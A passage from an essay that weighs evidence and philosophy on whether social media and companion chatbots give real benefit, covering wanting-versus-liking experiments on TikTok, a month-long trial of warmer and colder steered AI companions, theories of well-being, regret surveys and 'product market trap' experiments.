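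The second experiment, which ran online, compared people who did and did not feel addicted to TikTok. The researchers screened 721 people in Britain and the United States with the statement "I feel addicted to TikTok" and ended up with 122 who agreed and 113 who disagreed. If TikTok hooks people the way drugs do, the first group should have had a larger gap between wanting and liking. It did not, and the data were about three and a half times as likely if the groups had the same gap as if they differed. In neither experiment did the gap correlate with scores on the Bergen Social Media Addiction Scale, the most widely used questionnaire on the subject. The comparison of wanting alone was close to uninformative, since the data favoured no difference by only 1.5 to 1 and were compatible with a moderate one.

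The groups differed most clearly in how much they enjoyed TikTok. People who felt addicted liked it more than the others did, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they use it compulsively without pleasure. Gunschera and colleagues suggest that these people may be unusually sensitive to the rewards of social media, and conclude that TikTok produces the gap between wanting and liking that sensitisation theory describes, but not through the increase in wanting that the theory proposes.

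Feeling addicted is a poor guide to being addicted. In Wadsley and Ihssen's sample, 30 percent believed they were addicted to social media, but only 6 percent met the cut-off on the problem-use scale. The Bergen scale may not show who is addicted either. Ciudad-Fernández, Fournier and colleagues (2025) report in *Salience and tolerance are not indicators of problematic social media use* that two of the signs the scale asks about do not indicate problematic use. So the second experiment may have compared people who worry about TikTok with people who don't.

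Gunschera and colleagues were testing a theory of addiction, but people can want a thing out of proportion to their enjoyment without being addicted to it. Someone who will work as hard for TikTok as for Netflix, and then enjoys it less, has the kind of gap that a test for counterfeits would look for, whether the wanting is unusually high or the liking unusually low. But the comparison was not quite even, because Netflix viewers had a minute to pick something and then had to stay with it, while TikTok users watched whatever the feed gave them. People could well enjoy ten minutes of a programme they chose more than ten minutes of a feed, and that would not show that anything is wrong with the feed.

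### TikTok in grey, with the sound off

In the second experiment, every participant did the task twice, once for ordinary TikTok and once for TikTok in greyscale without sound. In a pilot study, this had been the best of three ways to spoil the app. Before each round, participants scrolled through that version for 90 seconds so they knew what they would be working for.

They liked the spoiled version far less, by nearly one standard deviation, but were just as willing to work for it. The evidence for no difference in willingness was firmer here, at between six and seven to one.

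Addiction researchers treat carrying on after a reward has lost its value as a sign of compulsion, and it is one of the three signs that Gunschera and colleagues looked for. They predicted that people who felt addicted would show it more, but those people did not. If anything, they adjusted their effort more than the others, though the evidence for a difference was very weak. So either TikTok's users are compulsive about it whether or not they feel addicted, or *α* does not respond much to how good the reward is.

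The second explanation seems more likely. Anything that makes people generally more inclined to say yes will raise *α*. Declining an offer meant sitting idle for up to 17 seconds, so people may have accepted partly out of boredom. They may also have wanted to do the task properly, and they completed nearly 99 percent of the offers they accepted. The prize was a few minutes on an app they could use for free on their own phones as soon as the study ended. They accepted more offers when more points were available, so the points mattered to them, but people often collect points for the sake of collecting them.

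If this is right, it weakens the main result too. A measure that doesn't change when TikTok becomes much less pleasant might also fail to change when people want one app more than another. Gunschera and colleagues could reply that wanting and liking are supposed to be separable, so a good measure of wanting need not follow a loss of pleasure. They can also cite earlier work that links this kind of choice to dopamine. But one would expect the same lack of change from a perfect measure of wanting and from a useless one. To tell which it is, they would need to try the task with a reward that people clearly want more, such as food when they are hungry.

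They acknowledge that drug studies or brain scans would get closer to incentive salience, and that they did not test how people react to cues. That is a large omission here, since "wanting" attaches mainly to cues. Someone who would not click very hard for ten minutes of TikTok might still pick up the phone every time it buzzed.

### A month with a warmer or colder AI

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, followed people over time, which neither the surveys nor the TikTok experiments did. They recruited 2,028 adults, representative of the UK population by age, gender and race, to talk to an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Of the 1,996 who had at least one conversation, 91 percent were still taking part at the end.

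They varied how hard the AI tried to form a relationship with the user. They call an AI relationship-seeking if it jokes, expresses emotion, claims to have lived through things, tells the user about itself and shows that it is invested in them. They controlled this with a steering vector, a set of numbers added to the internal activity of an openly available model, Llama-3.1-70B. Adding the vector at full strength made the model strongly relationship-seeking, while subtracting it made the model formal and distant. Unlike a written instruction, the vector kept working when a user asked the model to behave differently. They used five strengths (−1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1), and most comparisons were between the two positive strengths (the warm versions) and the two negative ones (the cold versions).

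The researchers randomly assigned each person a strength, a topic (their own emotional life or UK policy), and an AI that either did or did not remember earlier conversations. In a separate trial, 1,506 other people from the same pool had a single session and were surveyed again about a month later. The researchers did not randomly assign people between the two trials, so comparisons between the trials are weaker than comparisons within them.

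After each conversation participants rated, from 0 to 100, how likeable, engaging and helpful the AI was. The "engaging" rating measures people's opinion of the AI, not how much they used it. In the first session people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones, but by the twentieth the gap was 4 points. At the rates Kirk and colleagues report, the warm versions lost roughly 3 points over the month and the cold ones gained between 3 and 4, so only about half of the change came from people tiring of the warm versions. People found the two about equally helpful throughout.

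Attachment, by contrast, increased. Every Friday participants rated how far they agreed with the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week". Agreement rose by about 2 points a week on average, and faster with the warm versions. At the end of the month, people who had used a warm version were also more inclined to seek AI companionship in future, by about 6 points out of 100. A single session had no detectable effect of this kind a month later.

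Kirk and colleagues also measured what people did, not just what they said. At the end of the study, they announced that the servers would shut down, and participants could leave immediately or stay to say goodbye without extra pay. Forty-four percent stayed. The odds of staying were twice as high after a month as after a single session. Overall, people stayed no more often for the warm versions than for the cold ones, partly because many users of the coldest version also stayed.

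Attachment did not always increase with warmth. Most of these reactions peaked at a strength of 0.5 and were weaker at 1, where the AI seems to have put people off. With drugs, by contrast, bigger doses usually produce more dependence.

Kirk and colleagues fitted a trend to each person's ratings, counting the likeable and engaging ratings as liking and the Friday sadness as wanting. Both rose for 45 percent of people and fell for 18 percent. Another 14 percent came to like the AI more while wanting it less. The remaining 23 percent wanted it more while liking it less, which Kirk and colleagues treat as a sign that dependence may be forming.

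That 23 percent covers all five versions, including the cold ones, so it is not the share of people whom warm AI makes dependent. The effect of warmth is given by the number needed to harm, which is how many people must be exposed to something for one more person to be affected. By coincidence, this was also 23. It implies that about 25 percent of people with a warm version showed the pattern, compared with about 21 percent of people with a cold one. Emotional conversations had an effect of the same size. For people who had both a warm version and emotional conversations, compared with people who had neither, the number needed to harm was 11, or about nine extra cases in every hundred people. People were also sorted by the direction of each trend, so a very slight drop in liking counted the same as a collapse.

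Kirk and colleagues gave people standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, loneliness, social connection and general well-being before and after the month. The warm versions made no detectable difference compared with the cold ones, and the estimates were precise enough to rule out all but small effects. People did feel slightly better straight after talking to a warm version, but this lift shrank over the weeks. Those who talked about their emotions ended the month in slightly worse emotional health than those who talked about policy, but were no worse off than people who had only one session. The conversations may therefore have taken the place of something more useful without doing any harm themselves.

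### Missing someone and wanting them

Kirk and colleagues present these results as evidence that wanting diverged from liking. They measured liking directly, by repeatedly asking people how much they liked the AI. But they measured wanting by sadness at parting and the intention to seek AI companionship later. Neither is the cue-triggered urge of incentive salience. Someone can be sad at parting without feeling any urge to return.

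Participants also could not show wanting in the most obvious way, by using the AI more than they needed to, because the researchers set the schedule and paid them to keep to it. Kirk and colleagues asked people whether they wished they could talk to the AI between sessions, which is closer to ordinary wanting, but combined the answers with those to a question about acting on the AI's advice. The warm versions raised the combined score by less than 3 points.

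Most of the rise in sadness came in the final week, when people were about to lose daily access to the AI. The conversations ended for good on the fourth Friday, after stopping only for the weekend on the previous three. People would probably be sadder on that day even if their attachment had not grown. This also affects the 23 percent, because one high rating out of four is enough to turn a flat trend into a rising one.

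Even if attachment did grow, that could be a good sign. Old friends are usually less excited to see each other than they were in the first month, but they would miss each other much more. If friendships were plotted the way Kirk and colleagues plot their participants, many healthy ones would show liking gradually falling and sadness at parting rising.

Kirk and colleagues anticipate this. They agree that excitement fades in healthy relationships while attachment deepens, but reply that the sense of being understood also grows in those relationships. Each week they asked people whether they felt connected to the AI, whether it was aware of what they were thinking or feeling, and whether it really understood them. While people became more attached to the AI, their scores on these questions fell by 1.7 points a week across all versions, and somewhat faster with the warm ones.

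This is the study's best evidence that the attachment was hollow, but it has limits. Over the month, people felt about 10 points better understood by the warm versions than by the cold ones, and the weekly trends imply that this lead shrank by only about 2 points. So those who became most attached also felt most understood. The decline may also have happened because people learned how little the AI had grasped and corrected their earlier impression. That would support Kirk and colleagues' reading of the attachment, but it would also mean that users were becoming better judges of what they had.

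The study had no comparison group that talked to a human stranger for the same ten minutes a day, with topics from the same menu. If liking and the sense of being understood had held steady or grown in that group, the pattern with the AI would look like a fault in the AI. If both had fallen by the fourth week, the pattern would look like what happens whenever people talk on a schedule to someone they didn't choose.

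### The two studies side by side

The TikTok and AI experiments show that reported enjoyment can diverge from other measures of attachment when people use ordinary software, without a drug or an electrode. People worked as hard for TikTok as for Netflix but enjoyed it less. In the AI experiment, people came to enjoy the warm AI less while becoming sadder to leave it. In both experiments, the finding about enjoyment is better established because the researchers could measure enjoyment most directly.

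Neither study shows the growing pull that sensitisation theory describes, and neither was well suited to detecting it. Gunschera and colleagues measured effort only once, in people who already used TikTok. If TikTok and Netflix had both raised these people's wanting years before, comparing them would not have revealed it. Kirk and colleagues followed people from the beginning but did not measure how hard they would work to use the AI. A study that combined the two approaches would let people open a companion app whenever they liked, record what prompted each use, and include a weekly effort task and enjoyment rating.

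The gap between wanting and liking looks least useful for judging individuals. Based on the month-long trial, a system that flagged everyone whose wanting rose as their liking fell would flag about one in four users of a warm AI and about one in five users of a cold one. Most of the flagged warm-AI users would probably have shown the same pattern with an AI that made no attempt to befriend them.

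## What a gap between wanting and liking shows about benefit

Suppose researchers could measure wanting and liking perfectly, and found that someone wants an app much more than they enjoy it. That would be a fact about the person's mind. It would not yet show that the app is a counterfeit good. Getting from one to the other takes an argument, which might go like this:

1. The person strongly wants this activity.
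2. They get little enjoyment from it.
3. An activity that someone pursues but does not enjoy benefits them only if it yields some other good.
4. This activity yields no other good.
5. So it is a counterfeit.

An unpublished philosophy paper, *Liking versus Wanting*, describes an everyday case that seems to fit. A philosopher breaks up days of writing with a few games of solitaire and decides the current game will be the last. It ends without a win, and the philosopher starts another, knowing that the decision was to stop. By then the game is boring, the philosopher expects no pleasure from winning, and the thought of going back to work is not unpleasant.

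A gap between wanting and liking does not by itself establish the second premise, that enjoyment is low. The premise is false of the drinkers who went on liking alcohol as they came to want it more, and the people who enjoyed TikTok less than Netflix may still have enjoyed it quite a lot. The premise also concerns enjoyment that is felt. Pallies (2025), in *Hedonic Subjectivism*, doubts that the brain process Berridge calls "liking" is the kind of pleasure that matters most to philosophers, because Berridge thinks it can occur without being experienced. A weak "liking" reaction would therefore not be enough to establish the premise.

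### Whether getting what you want is a benefit

The third premise conflicts with a leading theory of well-being, the desire-satisfaction theory, which holds that getting what you want is good for you in itself. Heathwood (2014), in *Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, explains that in most versions the benefit is larger when the desire is stronger, and that the person need not feel satisfied. So if the philosopher wants another game of solitaire, playing it benefits them, however dull it is.

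Much of the theory's appeal comes from an idea Heathwood takes from Peter Railton. Railton argues that what is good for a person must be something they would find compelling or attractive to some degree, at least if they were rational and aware. It does seem odd to say that someone has benefited from things that don't attract them at all.

Derek Parfit's best-known objection to the theory is very close to a case of wanting without liking. Someone offers to improve your life by injecting you with an addictive drug. You will then wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for another injection. The desire becomes painful only if you leave it unmet for an hour, and you will always have plenty of the drug. The injections are neither pleasant nor painful. A theory that adds up satisfied desires implies that accepting would make your life better, which Parfit finds implausible.

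Parfit suggests counting only people's desires about their lives as a whole, or about large parts of them. Others would count only the desires that people want to have. Heathwood objects that some people never form such desires, and animals cannot, but their lives can still go well.

Heathwood (2019), in *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, proposes a different restriction and illustrates it with an example from Justin Gosling. A man has been working all morning and longs for a walk in the country. A deeply depressed acquaintance sends a note asking him to come round, and he goes with a sinking heart. He wanted to make the visit in the sense that he freely chose it over the walk, but in another sense he did not want to go at all.

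Heathwood calls the first sense behavioural desire, a disposition to try to get something. Its strength depends on which alternatives the person would choose that thing over. The second is genuine attraction, in which the thing appeals to the person and they look on it with some pleasure or enthusiasm. The more the thing appeals, the stronger the desire. Heathwood argues that satisfying a desire makes a person better off only if the desire is one of genuine attraction.

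This deals with Parfit's addict if the drug has no appeal and the morning desire simply drives the person to inject it. Such an addict resembles Warren Quinn's example of a man in a strange state that makes him turn on any radio he sees is off. Neither gains anything by acting on the urge. If the drug appealed to the addict, Heathwood would accept that it was a benefit. With no side effects and an unlimited supply, Parfit's offer would then be more like introducing someone to a new food or hobby. Lin (2016), in *Attraction, Description and the Desire-Satisfaction Theory of Welfare*, reaches a similar view by considering odd desires, such as a desire to count blades of grass. Lin argues that these matter to well-being only if something about their object attracts the person.

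With this restriction, the desire theory comes close to supporting the third premise. Heathwood believes that someone who is attracted to a thing and thinks it is happening thereby takes pleasure in it, though the argument does not depend on this. If he is right, a bored solitaire player is not attracted to the game in progress and does not benefit from satisfying the urge to play. People can still be attracted to something an activity leads to, such as being able to play a sonata, but that would count as a different good.

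David Chalmers's "Vulcans" are a harder case for anyone who ties benefit to pleasure. These conscious beings never feel pleasure or displeasure but still want to advance science and help others. If their successes are good for them, people can benefit from what they pursue without enjoying it. Pallies replies by imagining three people who hunt for rare flowers in the same way. One has the usual hopes and disappointments. Another feels as if he were calmly watching a film of the hunt, and does not really care about the flowers. The third is a Vulcan, and Pallies asks what a Vulcan's experience contains that the film-watcher's lacks. The question is fair, but a reader who already finds Vulcan lives worthwhile may not feel obliged to answer it. The third premise could be true either way, because a Vulcan's discoveries might be good for it as knowledge or achievement.

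### Is "wanting" a form of attraction?

Whether the neuroscience bears on the desire theory depends on what kind of desire incentive salience is. If "wanting" is genuine attraction, satisfying it is a benefit even without "liking", so a gap between the two is not evidence of a counterfeit. If it is only a disposition to pursue, the laboratory cases are real examples of Parfit's addict.

Researchers in the field use the language of attraction. Robinson and Berridge, for example, call reward cues "motivational magnets". But Heathwood points out that "attracted" has a thin sense in which electrons are attracted to protons, and in that sense even Quinn's man is attracted to turning on radios. A rat that keeps approaching a lever is attracted to it in at least this thin sense.

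Holton and Berridge (2013), in *Addiction Between Compulsion and Choice*, describe a craving very different from ordinary desires. Someone who wants to visit St Petersburg will usually lose interest if they come to believe that Moscow would be better. An addict's craving can persist even when the addict believes the drug is nasty, harmful and no fun. It is a desire for the drug itself, not for pleasure it might bring. The addict does not weigh it against other desires when deciding what to do. Like an intention, it leads to action unless something stops it. *Liking versus Wanting* goes further and argues that "wanting" is simply a goal, with no feeling of its own. On this view, an addict who cannot get the drug is upset in the same way as anyone whose goal is blocked.

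This makes "wanting" look more like behavioural desire, which is how Heathwood classifies it in a footnote. But the fit is imperfect, because Holton and Berridge say that cravings can be intense and crowd out other thoughts, whereas Quinn's man need feel nothing when he reaches for the radio. Ordinary cravings also tend to include some attraction. Pallies suggests that a hungry person in a restaurant switches between unpleasant thoughts of being hungry and pleasant thoughts of the food to come.

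To isolate "wanting", Pallies changes Parfit's example. This addict gets no pleasure from the drug or from the thought of it, and never has to worry about running out. An urge comes at regular intervals, the addict presses a button on a wrist device, and the urge goes away. Pallies judges that the addict is no better off than a similar person with no urges and no drug. That seems right, and it suggests that "wanting" by itself does not make anything good for anyone. The cocaine users who unknowingly favoured one button are a real case of "wanting" without any apparent attraction, since they thought both buttons were worthless. Outside the laboratory, "wanting" and attraction usually occur together, and someone who reports a strong desire to check Instagram could have either or both.

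"Wanting" can still be evidence of benefit, even if satisfying it is not a benefit in itself. Holton and Berridge ask how an animal that eats many foods could come to want each one about as much as it is worth. It could keep a running average of how good each food has been and correct the average after every sample:

new average = old average + (*V* − old average)/(*n* + 1),

where *V* is the value of the latest sample and *n* is the number of earlier ones. The animal then changes its desire by the size of the correction. Holton and Berridge propose that dopamine carries this correction and that addictive drugs boost it artificially.

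Suppose a drug is always worth 4 to someone, and their desire for it is also 4. The correction to that desire after each dose should be zero. If the drug adds 2 to the correction each time, the desire will reach 24 after ten doses, though the drug is still worth 4. So in a healthy system, strong "wanting" is a rough record of past benefit, and low enjoyment suggests that something may have corrupted the record. Low enjoyment doesn't prove this, because Holton and Berridge allow that the value an animal registers need not be pleasure.

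People can also be worse off without a thing that does little for them when they have it. Pallies compares two violinists playing at a party, a newcomer who would be thrilled by the guests' attention but does not expect it, and a diva who takes it for granted and would hate to be ignored. An attentive audience is very good for the newcomer but does little for the diva, although losing it would be very bad for her. In the month-long AI trial, the Friday question about sadness could not distinguish these cases. Someone might have been sad to lose the conversations because they were valuable, or because the person had come to expect them.

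### Worthwhile things that people do not enjoy

The argument depends mostly on the premise that the activity yields no other good, and ignoring that premise leads to wrongly flagging some activities as counterfeit. Suppose an adult beginner practices the piano for an hour every evening, often without enjoying it. A test based only on wanting and liking would flag the practice as counterfeit. But the player is slowly acquiring a skill, which many objective list theorists would count as an achievement. The player may also find the thought of playing a piece well very appealing, in which case the desire theory counts learning to do so as a benefit too.

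The benefits of hard study can also come later than the work. Heathwood describes a smoker who spends a month quitting, craves cigarettes almost constantly and never gives in. The month is bad in itself, but it may prevent cancer decades later. A month of revision can be similar. A researcher who recorded only how much the student wanted to study and how much they enjoyed it each evening would miss the later benefit that made the month worthwhile.

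Caring for a sick parent is different because the main good goes to the parent. A carer who acts purely from duty, like Gosling's man visiting his acquaintance, satisfies only a behavioural desire, and on Heathwood's theory gets no direct benefit. All four premises might be true if "some other good" means a good for the carer. Yet nobody would call the care counterfeit, because its purpose was to help the parent. So the argument has to be limited to things people pursue for their own benefit. Many carers do benefit as well, since people who love someone are usually attracted to the prospect of that person being comfortable, and Heathwood counts satisfying such desires as a benefit.

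To exclude these false alarms, we have to find out whether an activity yields skill, knowledge or friendship, which is often the question the test was supposed to answer. Whether a companion chatbot yields any good besides enjoyment, for example, is more or less the question of what friendship requires, on which Epicureans and Aristotelians disagree. The test is more useful when an activity offers mostly enjoyment. Solitaire provides diversion and not much else, so a player who finds it boring has little reason to continue. The same is often true of short videos.

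### Pleasant counterfeits

False passes are a more serious problem because the person may feel no different when the good is missing. Robert Nozick imagined a machine that gives people whatever experiences they want. Someone connected to it could believe they were writing a great novel or spending years with close friends, and enjoy it as much as the real thing, though neither the novel nor the friends would exist. Nozick thought most people would refuse to plug in for life, which suggests that they care about more than how their lives feel.

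A less exotic example is a contented man who believes that his friends admire him, when they actually despise him but hide it so well that he never finds out. He wants their company and enjoys it, so a test for wanting without liking would not flag these friendships. Heathwood considers the similar case of a person who never discovers their spouse's affair. Some philosophers hold that the affair still harms that person.

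Most measures of pleasure would probably detect a clumsy counterfeit, such as a false friend who keeps looking at the clock, but none can detect one that produces exactly the same experiences and reactions in the person as the real thing. Questionnaires, facial reactions and brain scans all record what is going on in the person, so they would give the same reading in both cases. A threshold strict enough to flag the false friends would also flag true ones. Measuring wanting as well does not help, because the deceived man wants to see his friends as much as he would if they liked him.

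A hedonist can reply that nothing is missing. If pleasure is the only thing that is good in itself, two lives that feel the same are equally good for the people living them. The hedonist might add that people recoil from the deceived man's life because contempt is usually discovered eventually, and friends who despise someone are unlikely to help when he falls ill. The example stipulates that none of this happens, but people's intuitions may still reflect it. Pallies grants that hedonism gives a simple, unified explanation of why very different things are good for people, and that hardly anyone doubts that pleasure matters. Pallies still considers the experience machine the most serious problem for the theory. Further measurements of the deceived man would not settle the dispute, because the hedonist and the critic already agree about everything he feels.

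Other theories explain what the deceived man lacks in terms of what his desire or pleasure is about. On a desire theory, he wants his friends to like him, not merely to feel liked, and they do not like him. On Pallies's view, the things people take pleasure in are good for them, but only if those things exist, and the admiration the man enjoys does not. Even hedonists can partly account for this. Pallies describes a version of hedonism, due to Fred Feldman, on which a pleasure in something real is worth ten times as much as an equal pleasure in something false. If the man's pleasure would be worth 50 were his friends' admiration real, it is worth only 5. To apply any of these theories, a researcher would have to find out what the friends really think, and could not learn that from the man's enjoyment.

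The companion chatbot's user is in a different position because they know it is a program. If the conversation itself appeals to them, they get it, and both Heathwood's and Pallies's theories count that as a benefit. If the idea of someone who cares appeals to them, they may be enjoying something that is not there. Ratings of how pleasant the conversation was would not distinguish these two users. An objective list theorist could say that both lack the good of friendship, even if they get something else worth having.

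### What the test can catch

A counterfeit can therefore be compulsive or pleasant. People keep wanting a compulsive counterfeit after they stop enjoying it, and they get nothing else from it. A pleasant counterfeit is enjoyable but lacks some further good, such as a friend's goodwill. The gap between wanting and liking can help detect the compulsive kind but not the pleasant kind. How serious that is depends on the theory of well-being. For a hedonist, there are no pleasant counterfeits, although a pleasant activity can still take time away from something more enjoyable.

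As used here, "compulsive" can describe behaviour that a person is able to resist. Holton and Berridge note that pilots and anaesthetists with addictions are remarkably good at giving up once they face random drug tests and would lose their jobs if they failed. Similarly, someone who can put down a phone when the boss walks in may still be using it compulsively the rest of the time.

The test works best when the person's enjoyment has clearly run out and the activity was meant mainly to amuse. For example, a viewer may plan to watch videos for ten minutes and still be scrolling, bored, after fifty. If the last forty minutes provided no other benefit, it would be reasonable to conclude that they were counterfeit. But some compulsive activities remain pleasant, as slot machines do for problem gamblers in the "zone", and those could pass the test.

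## What regret surveys measure

A gambler who enjoyed three hours at a slot machine may still wish the next morning that they had gone home after one hour. Regret comes afterwards, so it can count against something that was pleasant while it lasted.

Researchers and pollsters use "regret" for answers to three different questions: whether people regret a particular session on an app, whether they regret years of using it, and whether they wish the product had never existed. A person can say yes to one and no to the others. For example, someone may regret spending an hour on YouTube last night but be glad that YouTube exists. Someone who wishes Instagram had never existed may still have a good reason to open it this evening.

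### Regretting a session

Studies of single sessions largely agree on what people regret. In 2021 Hyunsung Cho and colleagues tracked which features people used inside social media apps and asked how much they regretted using them. According to the summary in *What Social Media Use Do People Regret?* (Guo, Fu and colleagues, 2025), people regretted passive features such as the feed more than active ones such as messaging and searching. They also regretted checking the feed out of habit, and drifting into recommended content when they had opened the app for something else.

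Guo and colleagues then studied 17 adults with Android phones for a week. Software took a screenshot every five seconds, and an AI model that can interpret images sorted 34,313 screenshots from social media apps by activity. While using their phones, the participants reported what they meant to do. At the end of each day, they reviewed their screenshots and marked the sessions they regretted. They regretted unintentional use most, and on social media they were most likely to regret looking at recommended content and comments. When they meant to communicate with someone on social media, they ended up doing something else more than 60 percent of the time. However, they regretted the sessions in which they strayed from their intention only slightly more than the ones in which they did not.

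In *Before You Scroll Again*, Ahmed, Enkmann and colleagues (2026) compared two explanations for why people regret time on social media. People might regret long sessions in general, or they might regret spending longer than they meant to. The study followed 21 people, mostly undergraduates, for a week. When a participant left a social media app, the phone prompted them to rate their regret from 1 to 7 and to say whether they had spent more or less time than they intended. The 1,445 regret ratings averaged 3.46, and the most common answer was the midpoint.

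Regret was about twice as strongly associated with the gap between intended and actual use (coefficient 0.76) as with session length (0.36). When Ahmed and colleagues included both in one model, the coefficient for length fell to 0.18, while the one for the gap barely changed. Based on the simple correlations, the gap accounts for about 23 percent of the variation in regret and length for about 4 percent. The interviews are consistent with this. One participant opened her phone to relax before sleep and found that two hours had passed, and others knew they were going over their intended time but carried on.

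This comparison probably overstates the gap, because nobody recorded people's intentions before the session. People judged what they had intended in the same short survey where they rated their regret, so someone annoyed with themselves could easily conclude that they had meant to stop sooner. Guo and colleagues did record intentions at the time and found only a slight effect, although they looked at what people did, not how long they took. They also found that longer use went with more regret. It seems safe to say that length alone is a poor guide to regret and that people dislike losing control of their time, but the factor of two is less certain.

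The gap between intended and actual use also doesn't measure whether the time was worthwhile. It is large when a planned ten-minute call to an old friend lasts an hour, and zero when a user plans an hour with a companion chatbot and stops on time, whatever the hour was worth. Even regret correlated only weakly with how meaningful people found a session (−0.18), so people sometimes regretted sessions they also found meaningful.

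### Predicting regret before it happens

Ahmed and colleagues also tried to predict regret before a session began, so that a phone could one day warn its user. They used only data that a phone and an $80 smartwatch can record automatically, such as the time of day, recent screen time, switching between apps, step counts and heart rate. They counted a session as regretful if the person's regret rating was above their own median, which was true of about a third of sessions.

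They scored the predictions by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen regretted session above a randomly chosen session that wasn't regretted. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. When a model had learned from 70 percent of the sessions a person had rated, it averaged 0.73 on the rest using phone data alone and 0.74 with watch data added. For people whose data it had not seen, it scored between 0.54 and 0.57, barely better than guessing. Even with a person's own data, the model reached 0.70, a common threshold for acceptable prediction, for only 5 of the 19 people with usable watch data.

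Those scores may overstate how well the models would work in real use. Ahmed and colleagues picked the training sessions at random from the whole week, so a model had usually been trained on other sessions from the same day as the one it was predicting. Some of its most useful inputs, such as the previous day's screen time and step count, stay the same all day. The model may partly have learned which days were bad, which would not help on a day that has just begun.

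The gap between intended and actual use is the best predictor of regret, but a phone cannot observe it beforehand. A phone could prompt people to state their intentions each time they open an app, but many would soon tire of answering.

Counting a session as regretful when its regret rating is above the person's own median makes sense for timing a warning, but not for judging whether an app is worth using. Someone who rated every session 7 would have no regretful sessions, because none would be above the median.

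### Regretting years of use

Regret about a period of one's life may differ in kind from regret about last night. *The relationship between life regrets and well-being*, a review of the research, describes life regrets as especially enduring and as arising from significant, pivotal events. Years of social media use consist mostly of very short sessions, with a median of 1.4 minutes in Ahmed and colleagues' study. People may have no pivotal event to look back on, so they may not think of their social media use as a regret until somebody asks.

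The best-known figures come from a survey that Jonathan Haidt and Zach Rausch, two prominent critics of social media, ran with the Harris Poll. They asked 1,006 people aged 18 to 27 whether they wished nobody had ever invented various products. According to their summary, which Willison (2025) quotes, 50 percent wished this about X, 47 percent about TikTok, 43 percent about Snapchat, 37 percent about Facebook and 34 percent about Instagram. The figure was under 20 percent for each of YouTube, Netflix and the internet itself.

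Haidt and Rausch call this regret, but the question is not about the respondent's own past. A person who has never opened X can wish it away because of its effect on politics. The poll also ranks products differently from Ahmed and colleagues' study of single sessions, in which YouTube had the highest average regret per session (3.80) and X had one of the lowest (2.53). In the poll, more people wished away X than any other product, and YouTube was among the products the fewest wished away. Ahmed and colleagues had only 21 participants, who mostly used apps other than X, so the comparison is rough. Still, this reversal would be surprising if both questions measured the same thing.

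In 2026 the Irish researcher Eoin Whelan asked 389 people aged 20 to 24, all of whom had used social media as teenagers, to rate 20 possible regrets about their teenage years on a seven-point scale. Marginal Revolution's *Do teens regret their social media use?* reprints the psychologist Chris Ferguson's account of the study. Spending too much time on social media ranked 13th. The top five regrets were not sticking up for oneself, being too self-conscious, not documenting memories, not learning practical skills and not getting help with mental health. Regret about social media did not predict how satisfied people were with their lives now.

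These results can both be right. Half of a generation could wish TikTok did not exist and still have bigger regrets about their own teenage years. A rank of 13th also does not show how strongly people felt, because it depends on what else was on the list.

Time also changes which regrets are strongest. Guo and colleagues cite research by Thomas Gilovich and Victoria Medvec, who found that people regret their actions more in the short term and their failures to act more in the long term. Four of Whelan's top five regrets are failures to act. Spending time on social media is an action, so one would expect it to move down the list as the years pass.

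Some of the harm from social media may also appear on the list as other regrets. Someone who spent school evenings on TikTok might now regret not having worked harder or exercised more. Those were the only two regrets on Whelan's list that were associated with lower life satisfaction. Ferguson's account does not show that social media caused either, but the low rank of social media does not rule it out. A regret also need not be a sign of harm. People with regrets about socialising with friends were more satisfied with their lives.

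### Paying for everyone to quit

Poll respondents can say they wish a product didn't exist with no money at stake. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2025) added monetary stakes in experiments with more than 1,000 American college students. It found that many of those who used TikTok or Instagram would have preferred the platform not to exist.

Each student chose repeatedly between keeping an account and deactivating it for four weeks in return for various sums. The researchers explained that a computer would generate an offer, and that a selected student would get it only if their choices showed that they would accept it. Asking for more than they needed was therefore a mistake, because it could not raise the offer and might lose them one worth taking.

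The students considered three situations. In the first, they would quit alone. In the second, the researchers would also have offered the other participating students at their university money to quit. In the third, one student's choice would deactivate the accounts of all the participating students, including that student's own. The table gives the results for each app's users, as the same economists restate them in *Product market traps in social media* (2026).

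| | TikTok users | Instagram users |
|---|---|---|
| Average payment they needed to quit alone | $55 | $47 |
| Average payment they needed if others also had an offer to quit | $39 | $37 |
| Average amount they would pay for everyone to quit | $24 | $6 |
| Share who would rather everyone quit, even without payment | 60% | 46% |
| Share who said they would prefer a world without the app | 33% | 57% |

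It may look inconsistent to demand money to leave and also offer money for everyone to leave. To see why it isn't, take a TikTok user whose answers match the averages. Count her well-being as 0 if nobody on campus uses TikTok, and measure it in dollars over the four weeks. Her well-being is then:

- −24 if everyone uses TikTok, including her
- −79 if everyone uses it except her

If everyone quit, she would go from −24 to 0, so she would pay up to $24 for that. If she quit alone, she would fall from −24 to −79, so she would need to be paid at least $55 to do it. The economists did not measure the −79 directly, but it follows from the $24 and the $55.

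A conventional estimate of what TikTok is worth to her would use only the $55. It would set her well-being without the app at 0 however many other people used it, so TikTok would appear to benefit her. Bursztyn and colleagues call her situation a product market trap because she chooses to use the product but would be better off if nobody used it.

Traps also make return visits weaker evidence of benefit. The trapped student's decision to open TikTok may come from what Kleinberg and colleagues call her thoughtful side, but only because being the one person without it would be worse.

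A platform can also make people who don't use it worse off. Among students who did not use TikTok, 83 percent were willing to pay for a campus-wide deactivation, as were 56 percent of those who did not use Instagram. For comparison, Bursztyn and colleagues ran the same experiment with navigation apps such as Google Maps. Students valued those apps even when the alternative was for everyone to give them up, and only 5 percent said they would prefer a world without them. So the wording of the choices probably doesn't fully explain the negative values for TikTok and Instagram.

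The evidence has limits. The researchers would run the campus-wide deactivation only if they recruited two-thirds of the students at a university, and they never did. In a draft of the article, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024) report that students in the Instagram experiment put the chance of the deactivation at 45 percent on average. Students who thought it more likely did not value the platform's existence more highly. The sample was also self-selected, since only 57 percent of TikTok users and 46 percent of Instagram users agreed to take part in a deactivation study. The median Instagram user valued the platform's existence at $10, so a minority with strong objections pulled the average below zero.

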